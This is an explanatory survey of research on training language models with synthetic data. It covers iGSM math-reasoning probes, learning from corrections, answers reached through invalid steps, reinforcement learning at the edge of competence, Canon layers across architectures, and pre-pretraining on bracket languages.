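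However, the probes cannot show exactly when the model works out a dependency. The name comes after the problem, and the model processes it through all its layers, with access to the whole problem, before the probe reads the result. The model may therefore find the dependency only when it reaches the name. Tracking dependencies may also be more useful in training than it seems, because when the question comes last, the model can save work by tracking them in advance for any quantity the question might ask about.

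### Errors that show up in the activations

The link between the probes and the models' mistakes is better evidence that the models use this information. Unnecessary steps are rare on ordinary problems, so the team kept each problem's text but changed the question to ask about a different, randomly chosen quantity. On these *re-asked* problems, the solutions to longer iGSM-hard problems contained about 0.4 unnecessary quantities on average.

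A probe could often predict these errors before the model wrote the first step. When the question came last, the probe had wrongly classed 76 to 83% of the unnecessary quantities as necessary, although it classed roughly 90% of all quantities in such problems correctly. The extra steps therefore seem to come mostly from a faulty plan rather than from chance in choosing the next word.

Wrong solutions usually failed when the model tried to compute a quantity too early. For the first such quantity in each solution, the probe for readiness was right only about 60% of the time on iGSM-hard, compared with 99% overall. When the probe was right, the activations indicated that the quantity was not ready, but the model named it anyway. In the other 40% of cases, the probe also wrongly classified the quantity as ready.

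### Why depth helps

A solution starts from known numbers and works toward the answer, but finding which quantities are necessary requires searching backward from the question. In the school example, the total depends on the number of backpacks in each film studio, which depends on the number of school daypacks, which depends on the number of film studios. The training solutions don't include this search, so the model has to do it within its layers.

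Allen-Zhu and colleagues compared models of different shapes on iGSM-hard, with the question last:

| Layers | Vector length | 21 operations | 28 operations | 32 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,920 | 71.7% | 46.3% | 27.3% |
| 8 | 960 | 99.1% | 94.6% | 82.2% |
| 12 | 768 | 99.5% | 96.0% | 84.3% |
| 16 | 640 | 99.6% | 97.0% | 88.5% |
| 20 | 576 | 99.8% | 97.0% | 87.4% |

The four-layer model has about twice as many parameters as each of the others, yet it did far worse. Most of the improvement came from going from four layers to eight, and the differences among the deeper models were small.

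Probes at each layer suggest why depth helps. Probes on early layers could identify necessary quantities close to the one in the question, but more distant ones could be identified only in later layers. One layer may handle several links at once, so a search of eight links does not necessarily need eight layers. Depth would also matter less if the training solutions included the backward search.

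### Training on mistakes and corrections

A model that writes from left to right cannot erase what it has written. If it names a quantity before computing the values that quantity depends on, it still has to produce a value for it. In Part 2.2 of the series, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) suggest that such errors are easier to detect after the model has named the quantity, because before that it has to choose among many quantities at once.

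The first method tested used a probe to detect errors during generation. Whenever the probe detected that the latest step had named a quantity too early, the program returned to the end of the previous step and the model tried again with random sampling. On iGSM-med problems with 23 operations, this raised accuracy only from 78% to 80%, even though the probe was 99% accurate overall. A perfect error detector helped much more. Beam search, which keeps several candidate solutions and selects the most probable, made no noticeable difference even with 32 candidates.

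Changing the training data worked much better. At the start of each step, the generator inserted a quantity that was not yet ready, with a probability called the *retry rate*, followed by a special token that marks it as a mistake. It could insert several mistakes in a row before the correct step. The team kept the number of training tokens the same, so models trained on more mistakes saw fewer problems. The table shows accuracy on the longest problems, with the question last:

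| Retry rate | iGSM-med, 23 operations | iGSM-hard, 32 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 84.0% |
| 0.05 | 83.9% | 86.9% |
| 0.1 | 90.6% | 87.2% |
| 0.2 | 91.6% | 91.7% |
| 0.5 | 93.6% | 93.9% |

The models did not learn to make more mistakes. With a retry rate of 0.2, they corrected themselves fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. A correct step remains more probable than any particular mistake, as with the damaged grammar strings. Leaving the mistaken words out of the loss, so that the models were never trained to predict them, made little difference.

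Adding this skill later was harder. The team used LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, to fine-tune models trained on correct solutions. With a retry rate of 0.2, accuracy on 23-operation problems ranged from 63% to 79% depending on the size of these matrices, which was at best a very small improvement. Fine-tuning all the weights raised accuracy to 88%, but took as many tokens as the original training.

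Allen-Zhu and colleagues suspect that correcting an error requires larger changes than detecting one, because the model has to revise its internal calculations to find another step. They did not examine those calculations. Their results also come from models that had never seen corrections, whereas a model trained on web text may have seen some.

Ordinary math solutions do not contain mistakes, so the team tested a way to add them that doesn't require understanding the problem. They took the name of a quantity from a later step and inserted it early as a false start. With a retry rate of 0.2, accuracy on 23-operation problems was 91.0%, almost as high as with real mistakes. At a rate of 0.5, it fell to 61.1%. Some of these false starts would have been valid steps, which may explain why adding too many lowers accuracy.

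### Correct answers with invalid steps

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) questioned how reliably a correct answer indicates valid steps. They trained similar models on iGSM-med and checked answers and steps separately. They counted a solution as valid if every name came from an earlier step, every quantity used the right inputs, the arithmetic was correct, and the last step computed the quantity in the question.

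Within the trained lengths, almost every correct answer came with a valid solution. On longer problems, the two diverged:

| Operations | Correct answers | Correct answers with invalid steps |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

The last column shows a share of the correct answers. At 23 operations, nearly half of these invalid solutions had visible faults, mostly text that the program could not parse. The others looked correct and failed only when the program compared them with the problem. Most of these errors happened not to change the final answer. In some solutions a step used the wrong quantity but got the right value, and in others a later multiplication by zero removed the error. Such coincidences are common when there are only 23 possible values.

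The 31.6% figure may overstate the number of logical errors. If a problem sets one quantity equal to another, a step that uses either of them is mathematically sound, but the program accepts only the one named in the dependency graph.

The original accuracy figures avoid this problem because Allen-Zhu and colleagues counted only solutions with valid steps. But Puduppully and colleagues could not match those figures on longer problems. By the same standard, their main model solved 39.7% of problems with 23 operations, compared with 76.8% in the original study. Doubling the training raised this to only 41.3%. Chance may account for part of the gap, since answer accuracy differed by about 10 percentage points between two runs of the same recipe. Still, success on longer problems appears less dependable than the original results suggest.

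They also changed the solutions in the training data to find out how much the written steps matter:

| Solutions in the training data | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of steps scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of steps scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 27.8% |
| Taken from other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 17.4% |
| None, only the answer | 87.6% | 24.7% | 17.7% |

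These are answer accuracies, and a model that always answers zero would score about 15%. The average for solutions from other problems is high because a model can solve short problems without useful steps, as the last row shows. On longer problems, valid steps raise accuracy substantially. The models trained on scrambled steps never wrote a fully valid solution, but they still benefited from the part that remained readable.

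The study also gives reason to doubt that short solutions show planning. The generator's question is normally about the quantity at the end of its main chain of calculations, so a model could write a short solution by computing toward the end of that chain. Half of the problems with 20 operations state no unnecessary quantities that a model could leave out. When the team changed the question, the share of correctly answered problems whose solutions included unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in problems with more irrelevant sentences. Nearly all the unnecessary steps belonged to the original chain.

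Even so, more than 90% of the correctly answered re-asked problems had no unnecessary steps, so the models usually did adapt to the new question. The evidence suggests that they learn to follow dependencies and often to select the relevant ones, but not that they have learned a procedure that works on problems of any length. They make more errors on longer problems, and checking only the answers hides some of these errors.

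### When reinforcement learning extends reasoning

*Reinforcement learning* (RL) trains a model on its own attempts. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program rewards the successful ones, and training makes them more probable. Researchers disagree about whether RL enables a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. It is hard to know which problems are new to a model trained on web text.

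Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested this using GSM-Infinite, a generator based on dependency graphs like those of iGSM. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then trained it with RL on problems from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. They counted a solution as correct only if its steps were also correct.

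They measured *pass@1*, the share of problems the model solves in one attempt, and *pass@128*, the share it solves at least once in 128 attempts. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128, so it only made the model more reliable. On longer problems, RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations also raised pass@128, by up to 42%. Pass@128 rose even on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were longer than any in the RL training and which the original model could almost never solve.

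Zhang and colleagues conclude that RL extends a model's abilities when the training problems are at the "edge of competence", where the model usually fails but sometimes succeeds. Easier problems leave the model little to learn, and it almost never earns a reward on much harder ones. This may explain why some studies found no new abilities after RL, since they often used standard math and coding tasks that pretraining had already covered well.

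*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically why some easier problems are necessary. In its task, a prompt lists the links of two chains in arbitrary order and gives a starting point, and the model must find the end of the chain containing that point. The model can write intermediate points but is rewarded only for reaching the right end. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the task for chains of every length without writing intermediate steps.

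A simplified version shows why the starting point matters. Suppose the model moves toward the end of its chain but has a 10% chance at each step of jumping to a random place, after which it is equally likely to reach either end. From $d$ steps away, its chance of success is

$$0.9^d+\frac{1-0.9^d}{2}$$

When the chance of a jump is reduced to 9%, the success rate rises by 1.2 percentage points for $d=3$, but by only about 0.003 points for $d=100$. From far away, the model succeeds about half the time whether or not its steps improve, so it can learn almost nothing from the reward.

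Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that if a fixed share of the training examples start near the end of the chain, the model learns to move one link at a time, which also works from starting points farther from the end than those in training. Training time grows at most with the square of the chain length. If every example starts more than a certain fraction of the chain away from the end, training time grows exponentially. The proof assumes a one-layer transformer with simplified attention that already moves forward slightly more often than backward before RL begins, so it explains how RL can strengthen a weak ability but not how that ability first arises.

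The team also tested the prediction on math problems similar to those of Zhang and colleagues. They used a model pretrained on simpler generated problems and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general language model. Difficulty ran from level 1 to level 20 for the first and from 1 to 15 for the second, and the table shows accuracy at the hardest level:

| Problems used for RL | Model pretrained on generated problems | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
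|---|---|---|
| Hardest level only | 43% | 53% |
| Equal mix of all levels | 85% | 96% |
| Equal mix without the hardest levels | 79% (up to 17) | 92% (up to 10) |

Leaving out the hardest problems did much less harm than leaving out the easier ones. Training only on very simple problems also failed, which agrees with the results of Zhang and colleagues. RL seems to work best when a model can solve some of the training problems often enough to earn rewards, and others need longer reasoning than it can yet manage.

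In 98 of 100 correct solutions to problems with a single chain of dependencies, the trained Qwen model traced the chain back from the question and then computed the values forward, according to another language model that classified the solutions. The RL reward did not require this method. The Qwen model wrote out the backward search that models trained on iGSM have to do within their layers.

How well supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on written solutions, works also depends on how difficult the problems are. In *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on iGSM problems and found that the best number of operations per problem rose with the size of the training set. Models trained on easy problems improved on those but got worse on harder ones. Models trained on hard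 problems, but too few of them, got worse at every level because they did not learn even the hard problems well. The pattern was similar for natural math data, where removing the 10% of examples with the longest solutions helped when the training set was small but hurt when it was large.

### What earlier training has to provide

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether RL can transfer reasoning to a new setting. They pretrained models on problems of up to 20 operations in one setting, such as animals in zoos, and added varying amounts of two-operation problems in another, such as teachers in schools. They then trained the models with RL on problems of up to 20 operations, split equally between the two settings. When the second setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, RL failed to transfer the longer reasoning to it. With 1%, the model could solve problems of up to 20 operations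 in that setting. The model had to learn a setting's basic vocabulary and rules before it could learn through RL to combine them into longer solutions.

Another experiment compared RL with *mid-training*, a phase of ordinary next-token training on selected data between pretraining and RL. Both used problems with 11 to 14 operations and about the same total computation. Spending most of the computation on mid-training and 20% on RL gave the best pass@1 on new problems of that length. For problems with 15 to 20 operations, spending 80% on RL worked better, and combining the two phases beat RL alone by 10.8%. Training on written solutions apparently teaches the model to solve problems of a given length efficiently, while learning from its own attempts better prepares it for longer ones.

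RL that rewards only correct answers can also reinforce solutions with invalid steps, like those that Puduppully and colleagues found. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested a reward that combined the final answer with the share of correct steps:

$$R=\alpha R_{\text{answer}}+(1-\alpha)R_{\text{steps}}$$

Including the steps in the reward raised pass@1 by 4 to 5% on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Giving the steps 80% of the weight worked well, as did giving no reward unless every step was correct. Both rewards also reduced errors in the dependencies between steps. The program could score the steps because it had the dependency graph for every problem, which ordinary math problems do not provide.

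## Comparing architectures on synthetic tasks

Generated data can also help researchers choose between model designs. Typical university experiments train models of about 1.3 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens of natural text, and at that scale the random seed can change scores enough to hide real differences between designs. In Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu found that scores on two tests of extracting information from documents varied by 8 to 9 points between seeds. The variation remained large even when the training data came in the same order and only the starting weights changed.

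Allen-Zhu therefore compared small models, mostly with 100 million parameters or fewer, on five synthetic tasks on which architectures' scores often differ by tens of points. Part 4.2 tests whether the findings hold for models with up to 8 billion parameters trained on web text.

### Five tasks for five skills

| Task | Skill | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Depo | Reasoning depth | Follow a chain of up to 16 links |
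| Brevo | Reasoning breadth | List everything an item depends on, in a valid order |
| Capo | Knowledge capacity | Memorize biographies after 100 exposures to each |
| Mano | Knowledge manipulation | Evaluate arithmetic expressions modulo 23 |
| Lano | Hierarchical structure | Generate valid strings from an ambiguous grammar |

A Depo prompt describes a cycle in which each node leads to one other node. The generator shuffles the links, so a prompt with five nodes might contain the pairs `B E`, `A D`, `C A`, `E C` and `D B`, where `B E` means that B leads to E. A query gives a starting node and a number of steps. For three steps from A, the path is A → D → B → E, so the answer is E. The model has to answer without first writing out D and B, which would reduce the task to three simple lookups. The first version, Depo1, has up to 375 nodes and 8 steps. Depo2 has up to 125 nodes and 16 steps,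 and spells each node's name with 5 to 7 tokens.

Brevo resembles the backward search in iGSM's math problems. The model must list the most basic items first, so it has to work out the whole order before it writes anything. In Mano, the model needs facts from its weights instead of the prompt. For the expression `+ × 3 9 − 5 12`, it must know the arithmetic tables and compute (3 × 9) + (5 − 12) = 20 without intermediate steps. Capo measures stored bits per parameter, and Lano uses the cfg3f grammar and two deeper ones.

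Every architecture trains on the same data for the same number of steps, and its score is its best result across several learning rates. The scores therefore measure how quickly an architecture learns a skill, not whether it could ever learn it. Results on synthetic data still contain some noise. On the Mano task, smaller models sometimes beat larger ones even with eight runs per setting, so Allen-Zhu looked for patterns across several model sizes and difficulty levels.

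### Transformers and linear models

A transformer can look back at every earlier token, which makes each new token more expensive as the text grows. *Linear* models avoid this by compressing the past into a memory of fixed size. *Gated linear attention* (GLA) has one of the simplest update rules:

$$W_t=\alpha_t W_{t-1}+v_t k_t^{\top}$$

Here $W_t$ is the memory after token $t$, $k_t$ and $v_t$ are key and value vectors computed from that token, and $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the old memory to keep. *Gated DeltaNet* reads what the memory already returns for the key, then writes only a correction. Mamba2 uses a different update rule.

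In the first comparison, transformers did best on Depo and Lano, Mamba2 did well on the two knowledge tasks, and GLA was the weakest overall. The comparison was not quite fair, because Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet had a built-in *short convolution*, which mixes the vectors of neighboring tokens, while GLA and the transformer did not.

### Canon layers

An induction head relies on an earlier attention layer to copy the previous token's information into the current position. Allen-Zhu argues that attention over the whole context is a wasteful way to move information by one position. A *Canon layer* does this directly, by computing a learned weighted sum of the vectors at the current token and the three before it:

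$$h'_t=\sum_{i=0}^{3} w_i\odot h_{t-i}$$

Here $h_{t-i}$ is the vector $i$ tokens back and $w_i$ is its vector of learned weights. The symbol $\odot$ is element-by-element multiplication, so each coordinate has its own four weights. The layer also adds the original $h_t$ to the result, which makes training more stable. Each transformer layer has up to four Canon layers: before attention, on the queries, keys and values, before the feedforward network, and inside it. Together they add less than 0.5% to the parameters of a model the size of GPT-2 small.

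Earlier architectures also used short convolutions. Primer, a transformer variant from 2021, applied them to queries, keys and values, and H3, a recurrent design from 2022, had one that Mamba later adopted. Allen-Zhu placed them at other points in the network and added their output to the original vector, which worked much better than Primer's arrangement on the synthetic tasks. Even Canon layers with fixed random weights clearly improved a transformer.

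### Results on the synthetic tasks

The largest gains from Canon layers were in reasoning depth. After training on Depo1 queries of up to 8 steps, a standard transformer had almost 0% accuracy on 4-step queries, while one with Canon layers had over 50% on 8-step queries. On Depo2, the standard transformer failed completely, but the one with Canon layers reached high accuracy on 16-step queries. Allen-Zhu estimates that Canon layers increase reasoning depth two to four times overall.

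On Brevo, the gain depended on the size of the model. The table shows accuracy without and with Canon layers on the version with one-token names:

| Layers and vector length | 70 items | 110 items |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, 512 | 42% → 84% | 12% → 26% |
| 8 layers, 768 | 64% → 88% | 10% → 45% |
| 12 layers, 512 | 89% → 90% | 40% → 54% |
| 12 layers, 768 | 92% → 92% | 53% → 65% |

Allen-Zhu describes this as a 30% gain in breadth, because models with Canon layers handled 90 items about as well as standard models handled 70. That overstates the gain for the largest model, which scored 81% on 90 items with Canon layers and 92% on 70 items without them. Canon layers also raised the transformer's knowledge capacity by 10 to 15% and the length of the expressions it could evaluate by about 30%.

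A Canon layer can replace at most one attention layer in a lookup, which is too little to explain the gain in depth. Adding Canon layers only to the first layer of the network recovered a small part of the gain. In some runs, models with and without Canon layers learned one-step queries equally fast and differed only on longer chains. Allen-Zhu concludes that Canon layers speed up a learning process that happens in stages. A model learns one-step queries first, then two-step queries, and each new stage requires changes to what the lower layers compute at earlier tokens. Canon layers give the training signal a direct path to those tokens. The experiments make it unlikely that the gain comes simply from replacing an attention layer, but they do not measure the training signal.

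Canon layers also reduced the need for position encodings. Transformers with no position encoding had scored near zero, but with Canon layers they roughly matched those with rotary encodings. The best combination was Canon layers with rotary encodings on only a quarter of the dimensions.

The results for linear models cast doubt on the value of elaborate memory updates. Adding Canon layers to GLA raised its reasoning depth from one step to four and doubled its breadth, so that it matched or outperformed Mamba2. Removing Mamba2's built-in convolution lowered its performance to that of the original GLA. Much of Mamba2's advantage over the original GLA therefore seems to come from the convolution's mixing of neighboring tokens.

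When every design had Canon layers, the linear models stored about 40% more facts per parameter than transformers, but transformers could follow chains two to four times as long. The linear models struggled to reach 99% accuracy even on one or two steps, and errors build up over a chain. If each step succeeded 95% of the time, a chain of 16 steps would succeed only 44% of the time. Memory size does not explain the linear models' shorter chains, because the links in a 75-node Depo2 prompt contain fewer than 1,700 bits, while Mamba2's memory holds about 1.2 million numbers.

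### Tests on up to 2 trillion tokens

For Part 4.2, Allen-Zhu trained 64 models from scratch on Nemotron-CC, a filtered web corpus that includes text reworded by language models. The models had 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters, and each 8-billion-parameter run cost about $100,000. Sixteen runs compared transformers with and without Canon layers. The table shows their average score on 13 benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, and on one of these, MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. The last column shows how much less training data the model with Canon layers needed to match the standard model's final MMLU score:

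| Parameters and tokens | Benchmark average | MMLU | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, 1 trillion | 57.7 → 58.9 | 44.5 → 47.0 | 25% |
| 1.3 billion, 2 trillion | 57.7 → 58.7 | 45.5 → 46.8 | 37% |
| 3 billion, 1 trillion | 62.3 → 63.8 | 53.2 → 56.1 | 32% |
| 8 billion, 1 trillion | 66.9 → 67.7 | 60.6 → 62.4 | 28% |

In all four settings, the worst run with Canon layers had a higher benchmark average than the best run without them. The standard models were strong. The 8-billion-parameter one scored 2.5 points higher than a similar model that Nvidia trained on the same data for the same number of tokens.

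The token savings are less certain. Moving the target MMLU score up or down by one point gives estimated savings of 26% to 34% for the largest model, and 21% to 46% for the smallest model trained on 1 trillion tokens. The saving in training time was smaller, at about 20%, because the first implementation made each training step about 13% slower. Later code reduced this slowdown to 2 or 3%.

The other 48 runs compared linear models with equal parameter budgets and memory sizes. Allen-Zhu also improved GLA and Gated DeltaNet by replacing a large matrix in their output gates with two much smaller ones and using the saved parameters elsewhere in the layer. All three designs, including GLA, had a built-in short convolution, so the table shows the effect of adding Canon layers at the other three points:

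| Design | 1.3 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLA | 56.9 → 59.7 | 63.0 → 64.2 | 67.6 → 68.0 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 58.0 → 59.4 | 63.7 → 64.2 | 68.0 → 68.2 |
| Mamba2 | 58.1 → 58.1 | 62.4 → 63.6 | 67.3 → 67.2 |

Without the added layers, Gated DeltaNet had a higher benchmark average than GLA at every size. With them, their averages were within 0.3 points of each other and their training losses were almost identical, although Gated DeltaNet still led on MMLU by 1 point at the largest size. GLA's gain from the layers shrank from 2.8 points to 0.4 as the models grew, so it may be negligible in much larger models.

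### What the benchmark average misses

With Canon layers, GLA and Gated DeltaNet scored higher on the benchmark average than transformers did. But these benchmarks mostly test knowledge stored in the weights. Allen-Zhu therefore wrote a simple test of retrieval from the prompt, which states the birth years of five people, mixes in unrelated Wikipedia text and asks for one of the years. The 8-billion-parameter models had these accuracies:

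| Tokens of unrelated text | Transformers | Linear models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | at least 99.1% | at least 99.1% |
| 500 | at least 99.5% | 94.9–98.2% |
| 2,000 | above 97% | at most 68.2% |
| 4,000 | 94.6% with Canon layers | at most 50.2% |

At 500 tokens, the weakness is slight in these models but obvious in smaller ones, where accuracy fell as low as 72.5%. The 2,000-token result is the clearest evidence at the largest size, since those prompts are well within the training length. A popular "needle in a haystack" test did not reveal the problem, and every model scored at least 99.4% on it at 500 tokens. The hidden sentence in that test is an odd one about a "magic number", which is probably easier to keep in memory than an ordinary birth year.

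The largest transformers answered the two-step birth-year questions correctly only about half the time. The linear models did worse, staying within 5 points of chance even when the prompt contained no unrelated text. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of the transformers' advantage. Allen-Zhu reports that models combining attention with linear layers did not solve the problem either, but has not published those runs.

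### Which predictions held

| Finding on synthetic tasks | At 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens | At 1 to 2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve transformers | No clear gain | Held in all four settings |
| With Canon layers, reduced rotary encoding helps on texts longer than those in training | Held | Held |
| Adding Canon layers helps GLA most and Mamba2 least | Not visible | Held for training loss, but not for every benchmark average |
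| With Canon layers, GLA matches Gated DeltaNet and beats Mamba2 | Similar scores, within the noise | Held for the benchmark average |
| Linear models are worse at retrieval | Visible, but less convincing | Held |
| Linear models learn multi-step lookups more slowly | All models near chance | Nearly all models near chance |

The claim that Canon layers never make a linear model worse held in the synthetic experiments, but it failed for the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba2, whose MMLU score dropped by 2.3 points with the layers added. The size of the token saving and the near-chance answers of 8-billion-parameter models were new findings. The improved output gates were also new, but Allen-Zhu has not published the direct comparisons with the original gates.

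The synthetic tasks predicted the direction of these effects better than their size. A design that could follow chains two to four times as long scored only about 1 point higher on the benchmark average. The prediction about depth remains largely untested on natural text, because even the best models could barely manage two steps. Some indirect support comes from BabiLong, a noisy test of reasoning about facts scattered through long passages, on which Canon layers raised the transformers' scores by 4.0 to 9.6 points.

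It is unclear whether all the predictions came before the tests. Part 4.1 first appeared in May 2025, and Allen-Zhu released the large transformers that July. But the synthetic results for Gated DeltaNet appeared only in a later version of Part 4.1, so the publication dates do not show whether those results preceded the large runs.

### How far to trust the comparison

One researcher designed the tasks, developed the Canon layers and ran the large-scale test. The choice of tasks can change how the architectures rank. For example, Xie and colleagues found that LSTMs beat much larger transformers on text generated by hidden Markov models, and none of the five tasks tests that ability.

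The large runs varied the learning rate instead of the random seed. Comparing transformers with and without Canon layers at equal learning rates gives eight pairs, and the model with Canon layers had the higher benchmark average in all eight. If the layers made no difference and the pairs were independent, a result this consistent in their favor would happen by chance once in 256 times. But the paired models shared a seed and data order, so the result is less conclusive than eight independent replications would be.

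The transformers with Canon layers also used rotary encodings on only a quarter of their dimensions, so the large runs don't show how much each change contributed. In the synthetic experiments, Canon layers helped even with full rotary encodings. Most of the linear models, which have no explicit position encoding, also improved with Canon layers. Canon layers therefore probably account for at least part of the transformers' gain.

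Other developers have since used short convolutions in much larger models. Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters that Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026, has four in each layer. Two follow the key and value projections, and two process the outputs of the attention and feedforward parts. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, points out that the release includes no comparison with a version lacking these convolutions, so their contribution to Inkling's performance is unknown.

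## Training on formal languages before natural text

In the experiments so far, researchers trained models on generated data to study the models. They can also use generated data to prepare a model for natural text. In *pre-pretraining*, they train a model briefly on synthetic sequences before its main training run, hoping it will then learn natural text faster.

### The method and its history

The procedure has four steps:

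1. A generator produces a corpus, such as strings of brackets.
2. A model with random weights learns to predict the next token of this corpus, often for only 500 training steps.
3. The resulting weights become the starting point for the main run, while the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule start afresh.
4. The model trains on natural text as usual, and all its weights can still change.

Studies differ in which weights they carry over in the third step. Some keep all of them. Others keep only the attention and feedforward layers. They discard the input embeddings and the output matrix, which hold one vector per vocabulary item, because a bracket or a logical symbol has no counterpart in the text vocabulary.

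The idea grew out of research on what language models can learn from non-linguistic data. In *Learning Music Helps You Read*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020) trained LSTMs on music or Java code and found that this improved the models' predictions of natural language. Ri and Tsuruoka (2022) ran similar transfer experiments with artificial languages, and a 2021 method called LIME used simple symbolic tasks to prepare models for mathematical reasoning. In *Injecting structural hints*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023) compared three properties of synthetic data and found that crossing links between tokens helped more than nested links or a vocabulary in which a few words are very common and most are rare.

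### Which formal languages should help

Crossing links put a language above the context-free level of the Chomsky hierarchy, but transformers cannot learn every language at that level. Hu and colleagues therefore proposed the *expressivity hypothesis*, which states that a useful language should have hierarchical structure, as natural language does, and be definable in C-RASP, the counting language that seems to predict which rules transformers can extend to longer strings.

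The experiments used four formal languages. Three were bracket languages: 1-Dyck, k-Dyck and k-Shuffle Dyck, the last two with 64 bracket types. In the fourth, the copy language, each string is a sequence followed by an exact repeat. After pre-pretraining, a 160-million-parameter model trained for 10,000 steps on C4, a corpus of cleaned web text. Other models first trained on random strings or additional C4 text.

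To compare synthetic data with text, Hu and colleagues used the *marginal rate of substitution*, the number of steps on text that one synthetic step replaces. Suppose a model needs 10,000 steps on text to reach a certain loss, but only 6,000 after 500 steps on brackets. The rate is

$$\frac{10{,}000-6{,}000}{500}=8$$

The total number of steps falls from 10,000 to 6,500, a saving of 35%. The measured results were:

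| Training before the text | Hierarchical | In C-RASP | Final loss on text | Rate of substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 3.780 | |
| 1-Dyck | Yes | Yes | 3.760 | 3.01 |
| k-Dyck | Yes | No | 3.743 | 3.57 |
| k-Shuffle Dyck | Yes | Yes | 3.741 | 7.15 |
| Copy language | No | No | 3.792 | −0.25 |
| More text from C4 | | | 3.754 | 6.65 |
| Random integers | | | 3.798 | −5.97 |
| Random binary strings | | | 3.810 | −6.60 |

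Training on the random strings first made the loss worse, so not every warm-up helps. Local statistics do not fully explain the benefit of brackets. Hu and colleagues generated imitations of k-Shuffle Dyck that matched the frequencies of its single symbols, pairs or triples but did not follow its rule. All the imitations helped less than the real language, although those that matched longer groups helped more.

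These results only weakly support the hypothesis. k-Dyck led to a lower loss than 1-Dyck, even though k-Dyck meets only one of the two conditions and 1-Dyck meets both, perhaps because 1-Dyck has only two symbols. The losses for k-Dyck and k-Shuffle Dyck are practically the same, given that losses varied by about 0.015 between runs. Both saved about 3,600 steps on text, but k-Shuffle Dyck has twice the rate of substitution because it achieved its best result after 500 steps, compared with about 1,000 for k-Dyck.

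The best amount of synthetic training is uncertain. Hu and colleagues tried four durations between 500 and 4,000 steps, or roughly 30 to 260 million tokens. For the languages that helped, the final loss followed a rough U shape as the duration increased, so too much bracket training interfered with learning the text. Since 500 steps was the shortest duration they tried, a shorter phase of k-Shuffle Dyck might have worked better.

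Training first on additional C4 text worked almost as well as training first on brackets. One step on this text replaced 6.65 steps of the main run, even though the main run also used C4. This is possible because the learning rate warms up separately in each phase, so adding a first phase isn't equivalent to making the main run longer. Some of the benefit of brackets may therefore come from restarting training with partly trained weights.

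k-Shuffle Dyck gave a larger saving with a model of 1 billion parameters. The model reached the same loss after 1.10 billion tokens, including about 30 million tokens of brackets, as it did after 1.63 billion tokens of text alone. This is a saving of 33%, and the rate of substitution was 17.3.

### Tests of grammar and retrieval

Hu and colleagues added two tests of what a model has learned from the brackets, because lower loss does not show this. *BLiMP* consists of pairs of English sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, such as "Diane watched Alan" and the ungrammatical "Diane screamed Alan". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. *Verbatim retrieval* uses passages in which someone writes down a list of words and later reads it again. A model that can look up the first list should predict the repeated list easily.

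k-Shuffle Dyck raised BLiMP accuracy from 71.0% to 71.8%, while additional text from C4 left it at 71.0%. The gain is no larger than the variation between runs, and accuracy fell on some types of sentence. The improvement in retrieval was clearer. The loss fell from 3.393 to 3.297, several times the variation between runs.

Another experiment tested whether the model, once trained on text, still uses what it learned from brackets. Right after pre-pretraining, Hu and colleagues identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for predicting k-Shuffle Dyck. After training the whole model on text, they kept these heads and replaced the output of each remaining head with its average. This reduced model predicted text better than models that kept a random half of the heads or the opposite half, but worse than the full model.

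The model therefore still relies on heads it developed for brackets. These heads may not handle grammar, since heads that find earlier tokens would also be useful for both brackets and natural text. On BLiMP, removing the other heads hurt judgments about word forms more than those about syntax and meaning, which fits the idea that the remaining heads deal mainly with structure.

### Other generators

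*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) trains models on sequences that each follow a different rule, whereas bracket strings all follow the same one. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at once, each according to the states of its neighbors. The paper uses a 12 × 12 grid in which each cell has 10 possible states, and a small neural network with random weights determines the updates. Each training sequence lists the successive states of one grid, with one token for each block of 2 × 2 cells. Because every sequence comes from a new network, the language model has to work out the update rule from the earlier grids, much as a model trained on many Markov chains has to estimate the transitions from the prompt.

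This generator can also produce simpler or more complex data. Lee and colleagues measured a sequence's complexity by how much a standard compression program could shrink it. The best results for web text came from sequences that compressed to more than half their original size, while the best results for computer code came from sequences that compressed to 30 to 40%, close to the 32% for the code itself.

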